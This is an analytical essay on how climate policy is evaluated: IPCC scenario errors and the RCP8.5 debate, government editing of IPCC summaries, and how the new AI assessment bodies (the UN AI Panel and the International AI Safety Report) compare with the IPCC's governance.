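Carbon pricing is the most studied climate policy, but governments use many others. In *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024) covered about 1,500 policies that 41 countries adopted or tightened between 1998 and 2022. They looked for sudden falls in emissions from each country's buildings, electricity, industry and transport, compared with a control group of countries, and then checked which policies had come into force at about that time, whereas evaluators normally start with a policy and look for its effect.

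They found 69 large falls, 63 of them within two years of at least one new or tightened policy. The average fall was 19.4%.

The method can only detect falls above a minimum of between 4.5% and 13%, depending on the case, so it could easily miss a policy as effective as the average carbon price. In addition, 70% of the matched falls coincided with two or more policies. The result of dividing 63 by 1,500, about 4%, is therefore not the share of climate policies that work. For the same reasons, the 19.4% describes the most successful cases and is a poor guide to the effect of a typical policy.

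A drop in emissions could also match a policy by chance. The 1,500 policies average about nine for each sector of each country, so some would fall within two years of a randomly chosen date. A match is therefore weaker evidence than the drop itself.

Some of the emissions cuts credited to carbon pricing may be partly due to other policies. Emissions from British electricity fell sharply in 2015 and 2016, and earlier studies gave most of the credit to a minimum carbon price introduced in 2013. But the government had also tightened air pollution standards, subsidised renewables and announced that it would close coal plants. In China, industrial emissions fell in 2016, after the pilot trading schemes had begun and the government had cut fossil fuel subsidies. Some of the 13.1% reduction that the meta-analysis attributes to the Chinese schemes may therefore be due to other policies.

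The study also partly tests the sixth assessment's statement that packages of policies tend to work better than single ones, and Stechemesser and colleagues found the same in most cases. In the buildings sector, for example, bans on fossil fuel heating and similar phase-outs were associated with emissions falls of about 32% when governments combined them with other measures, and about 13% when they stood alone. Taxation, which in this study includes emissions trading, was the exception. In every sector it worked about as well alone as in combination, or better. However, no large fall followed a pricing policy in the electricity sector of developing countries. The OECD (2025) attributes this partly to prices that were too low.

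This record falls far short of the Paris goals. At the time of the study, the UN estimated that governments' plans would leave emissions in 2030 about 23 billion tonnes above what those goals required. If all 41 countries repeated the average detected success once in every sector before then, they would close 26% of that gap, or 41% if they repeated the best one. A least-cost scenario that meets the goals assumes that governments can do several times better than their successful policies have done so far.

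### Too much growth and coal, too little solar

*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2020) compares actual outcomes with the no-policy baselines from the fifth assessment and from the SSPs, the storylines used in the sixth. Between 2005 and 2017, emissions from energy grew more slowly than in 83% of the fifth-assessment baselines and 73% of the SSP baselines.

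To find the cause, they split emissions into four factors:

emissions = population × income per person × energy per dollar of output × CO₂ per unit of energy

The growth rates of the four factors add up to the growth rate of emissions, so an error in one causes an equal error in emissions growth unless errors in the others offset it. If projected income growth is half a percentage point a year too high and the other three factors are right, projected emissions will be about 8% too high after 15 years.

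The main error was in income. Every SSP baseline overestimated income growth in every region. The population projections were quite accurate. Projections of energy per dollar were about right globally but too low in several poorer regions, which offset some of the income error. The financial crisis of 2008–2009 explains nearly all of the income error in rich countries but little of it in Asia, Africa or Latin America. This fits Tol's complaint that, in the scenarios, poor countries catch up without serious setbacks.

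The baselines leave out climate policy, but governments did adopt climate policies in those years, so real emissions should have been somewhat lower than projected even if the modellers had got everything else right. But few people would blame those policies for slow economic growth across the whole world, so they cannot be the main explanation.

Coal is likely to matter more from now on. Burgess and colleagues compared the baselines with the International Energy Agency's projections to 2040, which had far less growth in coal. In 2017 Justin Ritchie, a co-author of that study, and Hadi Dowlatabadi had already criticised what they called a "return to coal" in the scenarios. Their main example was RCP8.5, the highest of the pathways that climate modellers adopted around 2011. Pielke writes in *No, RCP8.5 Did Not Become Implausible Because of Climate Policy* that Ritchie and Dowlatabadi showed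 that the model behind it set no geological limit on coal and projected China's rapid growth in coal use during the 2000s into the future. In RCP8.5, energy from coal rises about eightfold, and people turn coal into vehicle fuel when oil runs short.

A least-cost model selects coal or solar power by price, so it projects this much coal only if solar power stays expensive. Modellers usually represent falling costs with a learning curve, in which cost drops by a fixed share each time total production doubles. If the share is 20%, three doublings roughly halve the cost. In RCP8.5 the cost of investing in coal kept falling, while Ritchie and Dowlatabadi found that the learning curves for solar, wind and nuclear power "remain static". Pielke adds that in all the pathways of that generation, including the low ones, the price of solar panels fell more slowly after 2011 than before. In practice the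 price kept falling, and solar power is still spreading "far faster than expected", according to the University of Melbourne's *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*.

A model that overstates the price of solar panels will also overstate the cost of replacing coal. The mistake about solar power therefore pushes the IPCC's cost estimates up, whereas Tol argues that they are too low. The two errors partly cancel out, and it is hard to say which is larger. A reader who knew only that the scenarios were idealised could not have predicted whether their cost estimates would be too high or too low.

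The scenarios were also wrong at the low end. Van Vuuren and colleagues report that many of the low pathways used in the sixth assessment no longer fit the trends of the 2020s, because emissions have not fallen as those pathways required. According to preliminary estimates, even the lowest scenario in the newest set overshoots 1.5°C before warming declines. Emissions have been lower than most modellers expected them to be without climate policy, but higher than they would have been if governments had followed the strictest scenarios.

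### Why did modellers drop RCP8.5?

The newest set of scenarios, which Van Vuuren and colleagues published in April 2026, contains nothing as high as RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5. In May, President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted" that RCP8.5 was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, call that claim false. The IPCC had made no such admission. The researchers who design scenarios for climate models decided to leave out such high emissions. They did say that emissions that high "have become implausible" because of the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends.

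Pielke, a political scientist who has criticised the scenarios for years and co-wrote the Burgess study, disputes the word "become". He argues that a scenario is plausible if it agrees with the theory and evidence available when its authors build it, whatever happens later. By this test, RCP8.5 was implausible from the start, because it needed several times the world's proven coal reserves and an end to a decades-long fall in the cost of solar power. He concludes that it was never going to happen, so climate policy did not prevent it.

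Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, reply that both explanations are partly true. They accept that RCP8.5's tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been particularly plausible, but they think a doubling was possible and that the world has moved away from it. When researchers published the pathway in 2011, emissions had risen by 30% in a decade, clean energy was expensive and electric cars were rare. They say the pathway was at about the 90th percentile of the baselines then available, and so represented a worst case.

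Climate researchers, however, often treated RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future without further action. Hausfather told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was "a reasonable criticism". The IPCC contributed to the confusion. Burgess and colleagues note that its 2019 report on the oceans and frozen regions avoided the phrase "business as usual" but concentrated on the lowest and highest pathways and used RCP8.5 as a reference. A reader could easily mistake the difference between the two pathways for the benefit of climate policy.

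The scenario collections also contributed to this. According to Burgess and colleagues, the middle of the fifth assessment's baselines was closer to RCP8.5 than to any of the other three pathways. This can be consistent with the 90th percentile figure, because the two claims concern different collections and the four pathways are so widely spaced that the nearest may still be some distance from the middle. Someone who checked RCP8.5 against the fifth assessment's other baselines would not have found it especially odd. If most modellers wrongly expect a return to coal, comparing their models with one another will not reveal the mistake.

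How much policy has achieved is still disputed. Answering that requires an estimate of where emissions were heading without it, which is the counterfactual problem again, on a global scale. Hausfather and colleagues use the average baseline from the sixth assessment, which leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100. The new medium scenario, which continues current policies, leads to about 2.8°C. They credit the 0.7°C difference to progress in policy and technology together. They reject measuring from RCP8.5, which would give a difference of 1.7°C.

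The 0.7°C estimate could be too high or too low. Burgess and colleagues showed that such baselines assumed too much economic growth, and correcting for this would shrink the apparent progress. But Hausfather and colleagues point out that many of the baselines date from the late 2010s, so they already include some of the fall in clean energy costs. Starting from older baselines would make the progress look larger.

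Pielke treats the falling cost of solar power as the continuation of a fifty-year trend that modellers should have expected. Hausfather and colleagues answer that policy helped produce the trend: the US government paid for research in the 1970s, German and Japanese subsidies created a market in the 1990s and 2000s, and China then invested heavily. They can both be right, since modellers in 2011 should have expected solar panels to get cheaper, and continued government spending was part of the reason they did.

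Everyone in this argument has a stake in it. Van Vuuren led the project that produced RCP8.5, and Hausfather and Peters wrote the 2020 commentary that the new paper cites when it calls such high emissions implausible. On RCP8.5 itself, Pielke has the better case, because researchers could have checked the coal reserves and the solar trend in 2011. This does not show that climate policy achieved little. The new high scenario, in which governments roll back current policies, still leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, and by 2150 its warming roughly matches that of the old RCP8.5.

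The correction took a long time. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi published their criticism in 2017, but the pathway's successor was still among the scenarios used in the sixth assessment. Climate modelling is slow. Van Vuuren and colleagues say that five of the projected years had already passed by the time the last round of model runs was complete.

### Why temperature projections are easier to check

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared global temperature projections from models published since the 1970s with later measurements. Most of the models projected the warming well, especially after a correction for errors in the amounts of greenhouse gas they had assumed.

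That correction separates errors in a model's physics from errors in its assumed emissions. Suppose a model projected 0.3°C of warming because it assumed that greenhouse gases would trap an extra 0.6 watts per square metre, but the gases trapped only an extra 0.4 watts and the planet warmed by 0.2°C. The projected warming was 50% too high. But the model and the planet both warmed by 0.5°C per extra watt, so the physics was right and the error lay in the emissions. The two can be separated because a climate model responds to emissions regardless of the economic or political reasons for them (RealClimate, 2026). RCP8.5 could therefore be a poor guide to future coal use and still be useful for studying how the climate responds to a lot of carbon dioxide.

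Models of climate policy are harder to test in this way. *Evaluating Process-Based Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change Mitigation* (Wilson, Kriegler and colleagues, 2017), written partly by people who build such models, gives several reasons. The physics of the atmosphere is the same in 2050 as in 1950, but people's preferences change, and a policy may alter the relationships the model describes. Income and energy prices both affect emissions and respond to them, so it is hard to separate the model's inputs from its outputs. The data are also worse, because few countries collected energy statistics systematically before the 1970s, while climate modellers can test their work against temperatures since 1850.

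Least-cost models are also hard to judge against history because they are not designed to reproduce what governments and markets actually do. A mismatch therefore does not show that a model has failed at what it was designed for.

A good match between projections and outcomes would not prove that a model is sound, because modellers adjust some of the numbers in their models to fit the past, and errors can cancel each other out. This is also true of climate models, so their builders test many quantities at once, over different regions and periods.

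These difficulties explain part of the difference, but habit and organisation matter too. By 2017, every IPCC assessment for about 25 years had included a chapter on evaluating climate models. Wilson and colleagues found no equivalent for the models behind Working Group III, in the IPCC's reports or anywhere else. Modellers had run smaller tests, though, comparing their models with energy use in American buildings from 1995 to 2010, the Indian economy's response to rising oil prices from 2003 to 2006, and transport energy use in Western Europe from 1970 to 2003. Each comparison led them to change their assumptions.

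## Do governments keep judgements of past policy out of IPCC reports?

Government officials have the most power over an IPCC report's Summary for Policymakers, which they can change at the final meeting, and much less over the chapters. If they suppress criticism of their past policies, that criticism should therefore appear in the chapters but not in the summary. Tol describes episodes from the second, fifth and sixth assessments as evidence that the IPCC avoids unwelcome findings, but only one of them clearly fits this pattern, and the motive in that case is uncertain.

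### How delegates approve a summary

One of the best-documented approval sessions took place in Berlin in April 2014, when governments approved the fifth assessment's summary on cutting emissions. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) counts more than 605 participants, including representatives of 107 countries. According to Tol, the lead delegates usually come from a foreign ministry or an environment agency. The chapters' lead authors are also there to explain and defend the text.

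The meeting takes the draft line by line. Delegates object or propose new wording, and the authors say whether they can accept it. If the plenary can't agree, the chair can send the passage to a contact group, a smaller closed meeting of delegates and authors, which brings back a new version. In Berlin, for example, Saudi Arabia wanted the summary to state that the report did not recommend particular goals. Switzerland thought this unnecessary, since IPCC reports are not meant to prescribe anything. They settled on the wording in the approved *Summary for Policymakers*, which says that the report "does not recommend any particular option for mitigation".

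Governments must unanimously approve every line of the summary. Chan, Carraro and three colleagues, all of whom worked on the 2014 report, mention one exception in *Reforming the IPCC's Assessment of Climate Change Economics*: the chair may record a country's objection in a footnote and move on. They explain that the report's authors can reject a delegate's wording, so delegates cannot force a false statement into the summary. But the report's authors have no power to force in a true statement, so the procedure should produce omissions more often than errors. Chan and colleagues say that this happened in 2014, when governments removed large portions of the text but what remained was accurate.

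Most of this does not apply to the chapters. Governments comment on a draft, and authors must respond to the comments but don't have to adopt their suggestions. At the final meeting, the Panel accepts the chapters as a whole, without discussing their substance. In Berlin, 12 developing countries recorded reservations about some of the data in the full report, but the data stayed in.

Governments can still influence the chapters in other ways. They approve the outline, which authors find very hard to change later, so a subject with no place in it may get little attention. Some authors also work for governments. Chan and colleagues report that several who worked on the fifth assessment were on their countries' climate negotiating teams, and that the IPCC's conflict-of-interest rules let them write chapters directly related to those jobs.

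### The price of a life in the Second Assessment

The second assessment, completed in 1995, had a chapter that put a monetary value on the damage from climate change, including deaths. Economists usually value a risk to life by what people will pay to reduce it:

*V* = *w* / Δ*p*

where *w* is the payment and Δ*p* is the reduction in the probability of death. Suppose people in a rich country would each pay 200 dollars to remove a one in 10,000 risk. The value of preventing one death is then 2 million dollars. If people in a poor country can afford only 10 dollars for the same reduction, the value is 100,000 dollars. The difference reflects what people can afford, but it looks like a claim that a life in the rich country is worth 20 times as much.

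Governments of poorer countries, especially India, were offended. In *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation*, Tol writes that the IPCC's Bureau sided with them instead of defending the academic literature, and that the summary "disowns the chapter". Tol was involved in the dispute through a paper on the critique that he later wrote with David Pearce, the chapter's first-named author.

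In a quieter dispute, Switzerland protested against a chapter on integrated assessment modelling because the agreed outline had not included it. Tol says Swiss officials privately gave a different reason: models that weigh costs against benefits produce a recommended carbon tax, and Switzerland did not want such a recommendation. The chapter stayed in the report, but the IPCC later reorganised its working groups so that one covered the damage from climate change and another the cost of preventing it, which left no obvious place for research that compares the two.

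These disputes show that governments will resist unwelcome economics, and that they can use a summary to reject a chapter that remains in print. The disputes are weak evidence of how governments treat evaluations of past policy, because neither chapter assessed the results of a past policy. The objection to valuing lives by ability to pay was also ethical, so people with no government to protect could share it.

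### What governments deleted in Berlin

The 2014 episode comes closer to Tol's charge. From 1995, governments had tried to negotiate binding emissions targets, and economists had predicted before the talks began that this would be difficult. Suppose there are ten countries, and a cut in emissions costs the country that makes it 5 but brings every country a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each gains 10 − 5 = 5. A country that backs out still receives 9 from the others' cuts and pays nothing. Every country therefore has a reason to back out, but if they all do, none gains.

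Tol says the draft summary set out this literature "with stark clarity and brevity" in its section on international cooperation, and that government representatives then removed it. Tol suggests they were unwilling to admit that 20 years of negotiations had been in vain.

Robert Stavins, an economist at Harvard, shared responsibility for drafting that section. Stavins (2014) published his letter of complaint to the three co-chairs of Working Group III in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* The plenary reached the section at about 10 p.m. on the Friday and could not make progress, so the co-chairs set up a contact group and gave it two hours. Several of its members, perhaps most, said they were negotiators under the UN climate convention. According to Stavins, approval required deleting whatever made any single government uncomfortable. Almost 75% of the text was deleted, including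 nearly all the explanations and examples. The plenary approved the remainder at about 3 a.m.

Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting* gives a second account, from the Third World Network, an advocacy group sympathetic to the developing countries' side. It reports that eight long paragraphs over two pages shrank to half a page, also a cut of 75%. The cut is well established, since the co-chairs concede the deletions in their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014), though they note that the authors agreed to the final text.

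The motive is less clear. Stavins wrote that delegates worked to suppress text that might weaken their positions in the UN negotiations. Raman says the trouble began with a dispute over whether to call the UN climate convention the "primary" forum for climate action. Developing countries wanted the word, and the United States refused. Raman also says delegates knew that negotiators were likely to use the reports in the talks on a new agreement, due in Paris in December 2015. Some of the lost text may also have criticised earlier agreements. But Tol is only guessing when he suggests that governments were embarrassed about the past, and Stavins, who was present, emphasises the negotiations then under way.

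Stavins attached both the draft and the approved version to the letter, and comparing them would help to show why governments cut text. Governments embarrassed about the past would probably have removed judgements of earlier treaties but kept descriptions of future options, while governments protecting their negotiating positions would probably have removed both.

The longest dispute in Berlin was also about the negotiations. The draft summary showed how emissions had grown since 1970 in countries grouped by income. Developing countries called the method flawed and feared that rich countries would use it to divide them in the talks. Raman reports that some rich countries did call the data a "weapon" for the negotiations. After five days of argument, the text and graphs were removed from the summary.

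A smaller change fits Tol's charge better, because governments softened an economic judgement on a policy that some of them were still carrying out. The draft said that reducing fossil fuel subsidies could cut emissions "at negative social cost", meaning that society would save money by doing it. Saudi Arabia led the objections. The approved sentence extended the point to subsidies in other sectors and dropped the claim about cost.

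In *The Final Stage of IPCC AR5*, Stavins (2014) describes putting all of the deleted text on international cooperation into the draft of the full Synthesis Report six months later. Governments approve that report section by section. Stavins spent two days in contact groups and met nearly a dozen delegations separately. This time Stavins answered most objections by adding material from the underlying reports, and removed only one sentence. Governments thus accepted the text they had refused in the summary, in a longer report that they had more time to discuss and that fewer people would read.

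Tol therefore seems to overstate the case when he writes in his abstract that the fifth assessment "found it impossible" to acknowledge that the negotiations were bound to fail. He concedes in a footnote that IPCC chapters contain much controversial material, though far fewer people read them. But Stavins and the other authors did not try to restore the text to the Synthesis Report's summary, because they saw no point. Stavins calls this self-censorship. It is harder to detect than a deletion, because the material never reaches the delegates.

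Governments have sometimes accepted criticism of past efforts. The Synthesis Report of the fourth assessment, IPCC (2007), says that "to be more environmentally effective", future efforts would need deeper cuts covering a larger share of global emissions. The wording is mild, but it implies that the existing agreements had done too little.

Governments also object to statements about future policy. *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (2025), a study of when countries dispute the interpretation of climate science, reports that fossil-fuel-producing countries got references to the need to phase out fossil fuels removed during approval of the sixth assessment. This is evidence against Tol's view that governments "do not much mind criticism of their plans".

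### What did the sixth assessment leave out?

Tol says in the abstract of the 2022 paper that the sixth assessment "by and large omitted" the research on ex post policy evaluation. In the paper itself he makes a narrower claim, accepting that the chapters on policy instruments and international cooperation used empirical evidence. In a footnote he quotes the chapter on instruments, which found, with "robust" evidence and "high" agreement, that most of the policies researchers had assessed had reduced emissions, especially the EU's emissions trading and British Columbia's carbon tax.

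Tol's remaining complaint is about the chapter on long-term pathways, which presented model estimates of the cost of emission cuts. According to Tol, the chapter essentially ignored statistical studies of what cuts had cost in practice and didn't use them to check the models.

Tol thinks politics may explain this. When global emissions rise, every government can blame the others, but an evaluation of a particular policy has what Tol calls "a readily identifiable sponsor". One study Tol cites found that an energy efficiency programme destroyed value. Another found that, of the carbon taxes in five northern European countries, only Finland's had cut emissions. Ministers responsible for such policies would dislike seeing either result in a UN report.

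But line-by-line approval cannot have removed the cost studies, because they are missing from a chapter, and governments do not approve chapters line by line. Officials' written comments might have discouraged the authors from including the studies, or the authors might have left them out to avoid trouble, but Tol gives no example of either. The missing comparison would also embarrass the modellers, since by Tol's count most of their models overestimate the effect of a carbon price. The episode is therefore better evidence for Tol's claim that the IPCC finds self-criticism difficult than for the claim that governments suppress criticism of themselves.

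### Politics or something duller?

Slow publication explains part of the neglect. Tol dates the first ex post study of a carbon tax to 2011, more than 20 years after the first carbon taxes were introduced, and the first attempt to fit a model to data on actual climate policy to 2014. The fifth assessment came out that year, and Tol is willing to excuse its neglect of such work. By the sixth assessment, researchers had published dozens of evaluations of carbon pricing. However, most of the evaluations described earlier measured emissions, and Tol does not say how many usable studies of cost existed.

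The IPCC's duty to be neutral about policy is a weaker explanation. It may make authors cautious about calling a policy a failure, but the chapter on instruments still reported whether policies had worked, and the cost per tonne of past emission cuts is the same sort of factual question.

A shortage of economists probably matters more. Chan and colleagues say that the workload and the dealings with governments put off many of the best climate economists. People who wrote the 2014 mitigation report volunteered for four week-long meetings, mostly in places that took several flights to reach, and some then had to negotiate the summary with professional diplomats. Two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Joseph Stiglitz, wrote for the second assessment, and Tol says that no economist of similar stature has taken part since. Political pressure may contribute indirectly to the shortage, because economists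 who dislike it stay away, leaving the next chapter with fewer authors who know the empirical literature.

The lack of a shared method also explains why the sixth assessment used empirical evidence in one chapter and neglected it in another. Authors who write about policy instruments can discuss evaluations one at a time, but those who write about pathways need figures they can compare with thousands of model runs. They had a database of scenarios in a common format but nothing similar for the results of real policies. A systematic review of carbon pricing appeared only in 2024, and it covered emissions rather than costs. The lack of a shared method probably explains the missing cost studies better than political pressure does, though nobody has tested the two explanations against each other.

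One test would be to compare the policy evaluations that IPCC authors used with those they left out. If slow publication or poor methods explain the omissions, favourable and unfavourable evaluations should be missing about equally often. If political pressure explains them, the missing evaluations should be mainly unfavourable ones, especially those about governments that were active in the review. If a shortage of economists explains them, the gaps should be largest in chapters that had few economists.

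Researchers could also trace a finding through successive drafts. Chapter drafts and the comments on them are public, and the IPCC's *Comments on the Final Draft Summary for Policymakers* runs to 310 pages for the Berlin session alone. If a finding disappears after a government objects in writing, politics is the likely reason. If it never appeared in any draft, the cause probably lies with the authors or the literature. Self-censorship could also keep a finding out of every draft, so researchers would need to interview the authors in confidence too.

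Discussion at the meetings is harder to trace because contact groups meet in private and the IPCC's draft minutes leave out speakers' names. In Bangkok, Saudi Arabia suggested labelling each statement only as coming from a developed or a developing country (Templeton and Wilkins, 2026, *Summary of the 64th Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*).

The seventh assessment will be a better test of Tol's explanation than any earlier one, because its authors have far more evidence to draw on. If its chapters report that particular policies cost too much or did too little, and the approved summary omits these findings, his explanation will look much stronger. If the chapters omit them too, the governments' line-by-line editing of the summary cannot be the main cause.

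### Why keep line-by-line approval?

Governments cannot easily disown a statement they have approved. According to *Governmental approval*, participants generally expect that nobody can question statements in a summary the Panel has approved in other international forums, above all the UN climate talks. Two former members of the IPCC's Bureau, Chris Field and Vicente Barros, wrote that approval sessions create "broadly shared ownership" of the science. Negotiators can then argue about what to do instead of whether the planet is warming.

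Stavins accepts much of this. In Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, a follow-up to the published letter, he wrote that government approval gives the IPCC political credibility and forces governments to pay attention to its reports. The world's governments have unanimously agreed that climate change is real, that people cause it and that it poses significant threats. They would not have had to agree to anything in a report by an independent academy.

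The researchers who wrote the 2014 report disagreed about how serious the damage was. Carbon Brief reported that Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs, defended the approved summary in one of three *Science* articles on the Berlin session. He called it "scientifically credible" because the authors had kept it consistent with the full report. David Victor, who co-wrote another of the articles, told National Geographic (2014) that bodies that need consensus handle politically difficult subjects very badly, and he saw no way to fix this. In the third, *Political implications of data presentation*, Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha argued that government approval is worth preserving because it distinguishes the IPCC's work from the many technical reports. They thought insulating the authors from governments would probably make the summary less relevant to policy.

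The argument that approval gives governments ownership of the findings is strong for basic climate science, where governments have approved conclusions that some of them disliked. It is weaker for policy evaluation, because a government that vetoes a finding about its own subsidy has not taken ownership of that finding, and can then use the approved summary to avoid the subject. After references to phasing out fossil fuels were removed from the sixth assessment, a spokesperson for a UN climate conference could say that the United Arab Emirates was simply "quoting the science". An omission can therefore gain some of the authority of an approved statement.

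### The dispute over the seventh assessment's timetable

Governments can also limit a report's influence by delaying it. Since 2024 they have argued over whether the whole seventh assessment must be ready for the 2028 stocktake. IISD's summary of the October 2025 session in Lima quotes an analysis that calls the debate "unprecedented in the history of the IPCC". Governments agreed the timetable with little difficulty in the two previous cycles. Many delegates in Lima complained that governments were micromanaging the elected Bureau.

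Another attempt failed in Bangkok in March 2026. At the same meeting, Saudi Arabia asked for the Panel or the Bureau to approve invitations to workshops. A month earlier, the IPCC had held a workshop on how to assess ex post evidence. In October the Panel met in Addis Ababa and failed to agree for the sixth time in a row. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia have been among the strongest supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay by "a handful of countries" a travesty.

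The countries that want more time have practical reasons. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and Bomzan says a schedule built around the stocktake would leave them less than three years, which would be unprecedented. Supporters of a slower schedule say governments need time to review the drafts, and that fitting the reports to a political event would politicise the science. Both sides say they want developing countries to participate more fully.

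If the mitigation report came late, the people who judge the world's progress in the stocktake would miss much of the newest evidence on policy. This would suit a government that fears criticism, but it would also be a side effect of giving authors enough time. It is unclear from the delegates' public statements which motive matters more.

Even the fastest of the four proposed schedules would deliver the mitigation report in September 2028, three months after the stocktake's technical phase ends but before the final summit. Skea had warned that all three reports could come out by the end of 2028 only if governments agreed a timetable before the end of 2026. In December they put off the decision again, until March. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of Working Group I, said afterwards that the IPCC could continue its work, but "under very difficult conditions", as Carbon Brief reported. If the mitigation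 report misses the summit, governments there will have to rely on the previous one, from April 2022.

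## What have the AI assessment bodies copied from the IPCC?

People who called for an "IPCC for AI" in 2023 wanted different things from the IPCC model. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues proposed in *Nature* an IPCC-like body for digital technology in general, including social media. One of their concerns was that companies held the data researchers would need to study its effects. In October, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote in the *Financial Times* that governments needed an expert-led body to tell them what AI systems could do and what to expect next. In 2024, researchers writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, suggested that the UN cover AI's opportunities and risks broadly, and that a separate group of scientists concentrate on the risks of the most advanced systems.

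The work is now roughly divided between the UN AI Panel, which has a broad remit, and the International AI Safety Report, which has a narrow one. Both have copied the IPCC's basic task of summarising research for governments without telling them what to do, but neither has copied its line-by-line approval by governments.

One proposal would have put a much weaker check in its place. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) aimed to balance scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Under the detailed plan, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a committee of experts would draft an annual report, and an advisory council could review it and add footnotes, which can record an objection but leave the disputed sentence in place. The General Assembly created no such council.

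### What the General Assembly set up

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI. They then negotiated its terms for several months. The General Assembly adopted the terms by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The terms are in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, 2025).

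The resolution provides for 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. Each year they must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and they may add briefs on particular subjects. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties. The co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

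The Panel is not allowed to deal with military AI, a subject on which governments would probably be especially unwilling to have their decisions reviewed.

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, picked the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, after two UN agencies and the UN's digital technologies office reviewed them. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

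The US representative called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States also would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it disliked "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. The country that rejected the Panel is also the one with the most AI to assess. By the Panel's own figures, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

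### How the International AI Safety Report works

The second body began with one government, the UK, which announced the report at its Bletchley summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to chair it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists an interim version in May 2024 and a first full report in January 2025. Another followed in February 2026.

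The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gives the chair the final say over who writes the report. A secretariat advises on the choice and recruits the writers. It also works with the participating countries to form an advisory panel, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Governments' nominees can therefore comment on a draft before publication, much as officials do at the IPCC, but they have no final session at which to remove text they object to.

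| | IPCC | UN AI Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Governments elect the Bureau, whose members choose the authors | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list | The UK chose the chair, who has the final say on the writers |
| Who approves the text | Governments, line by line for the summary | The 40 members | The chair and writers, after comments from the advisory panel |
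| Who funds | Member governments, voluntarily | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, voluntarily | The UK government |
| How often | One full assessment about every seven years | Every year, plus briefs | About every year |
| What it may recommend | Nothing, though it may set out options and their effects | Nothing | Nothing |
| Must it review earlier reports? | No general duty, though Working Group I regularly evaluates climate models | No | Later editions build on earlier ones |

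The two AI bodies are less separate than the table suggests. Bengio also co-chairs the UN AI Panel, with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The two briefed the General Assembly in June 2026. Ressa told delegates that the Panel had relied on the Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Any agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two groups had worked independently. The overlap resembles the one between climate modellers and IPCC authors.

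### Who controls the UN AI Panel's text?

In its first report, published on 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) states that it "exercised full discretion" over the content. On paper, then, the Panel has no equivalent of the approval session, the strongest means by which governments influence the IPCC. If the Panel neglects evidence about past policies, such a session will not be the reason.

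Bengio explained to the General Assembly how the members reached agreement. Seven working groups wrote the drafts, which every member could read, and the whole Panel met weekly. A smaller editorial group, open to any member, made urgent decisions. At the end, each member could sign off the text or have a disagreement stated in the report, and nobody chose to disagree. A single objector could have added a dissent but not removed a finding, which is nearly the reverse of the IPCC's rule.

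Scientists can still water down a report without government involvement. Ressa told delegates that when 40 people have to agree, they move towards the centre, and that delegates should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that a panel charged with documenting disagreement has published a "smoothed" consensus. According to the disclaimer in the panel's report, members need not endorse every point, but it does not identify the points they disputed.

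The IPCC publishes its drafts and the comments on them, so outsiders can trace a finding through them. The UN AI Panel dropped this useful practice along with government approval. It had about three months between its first meeting and its report, and it left wider consultation with outside experts for later. Tucker and colleagues want it to publish meeting summaries, the evidence it receives and its responses to feedback. Without such records, outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had pressed for a change. The UK asked members in February to make their working procedures public, and in June it was still asking whether they would publish their methodology.

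Governments set those procedures for the IPCC. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* points out that the AI Panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs must write their own, with no guidance from governments or the resolution. This gives them more freedom than an IPCC Bureau has, but less protection if a government later complains that they wrote the rules to suit themselves.

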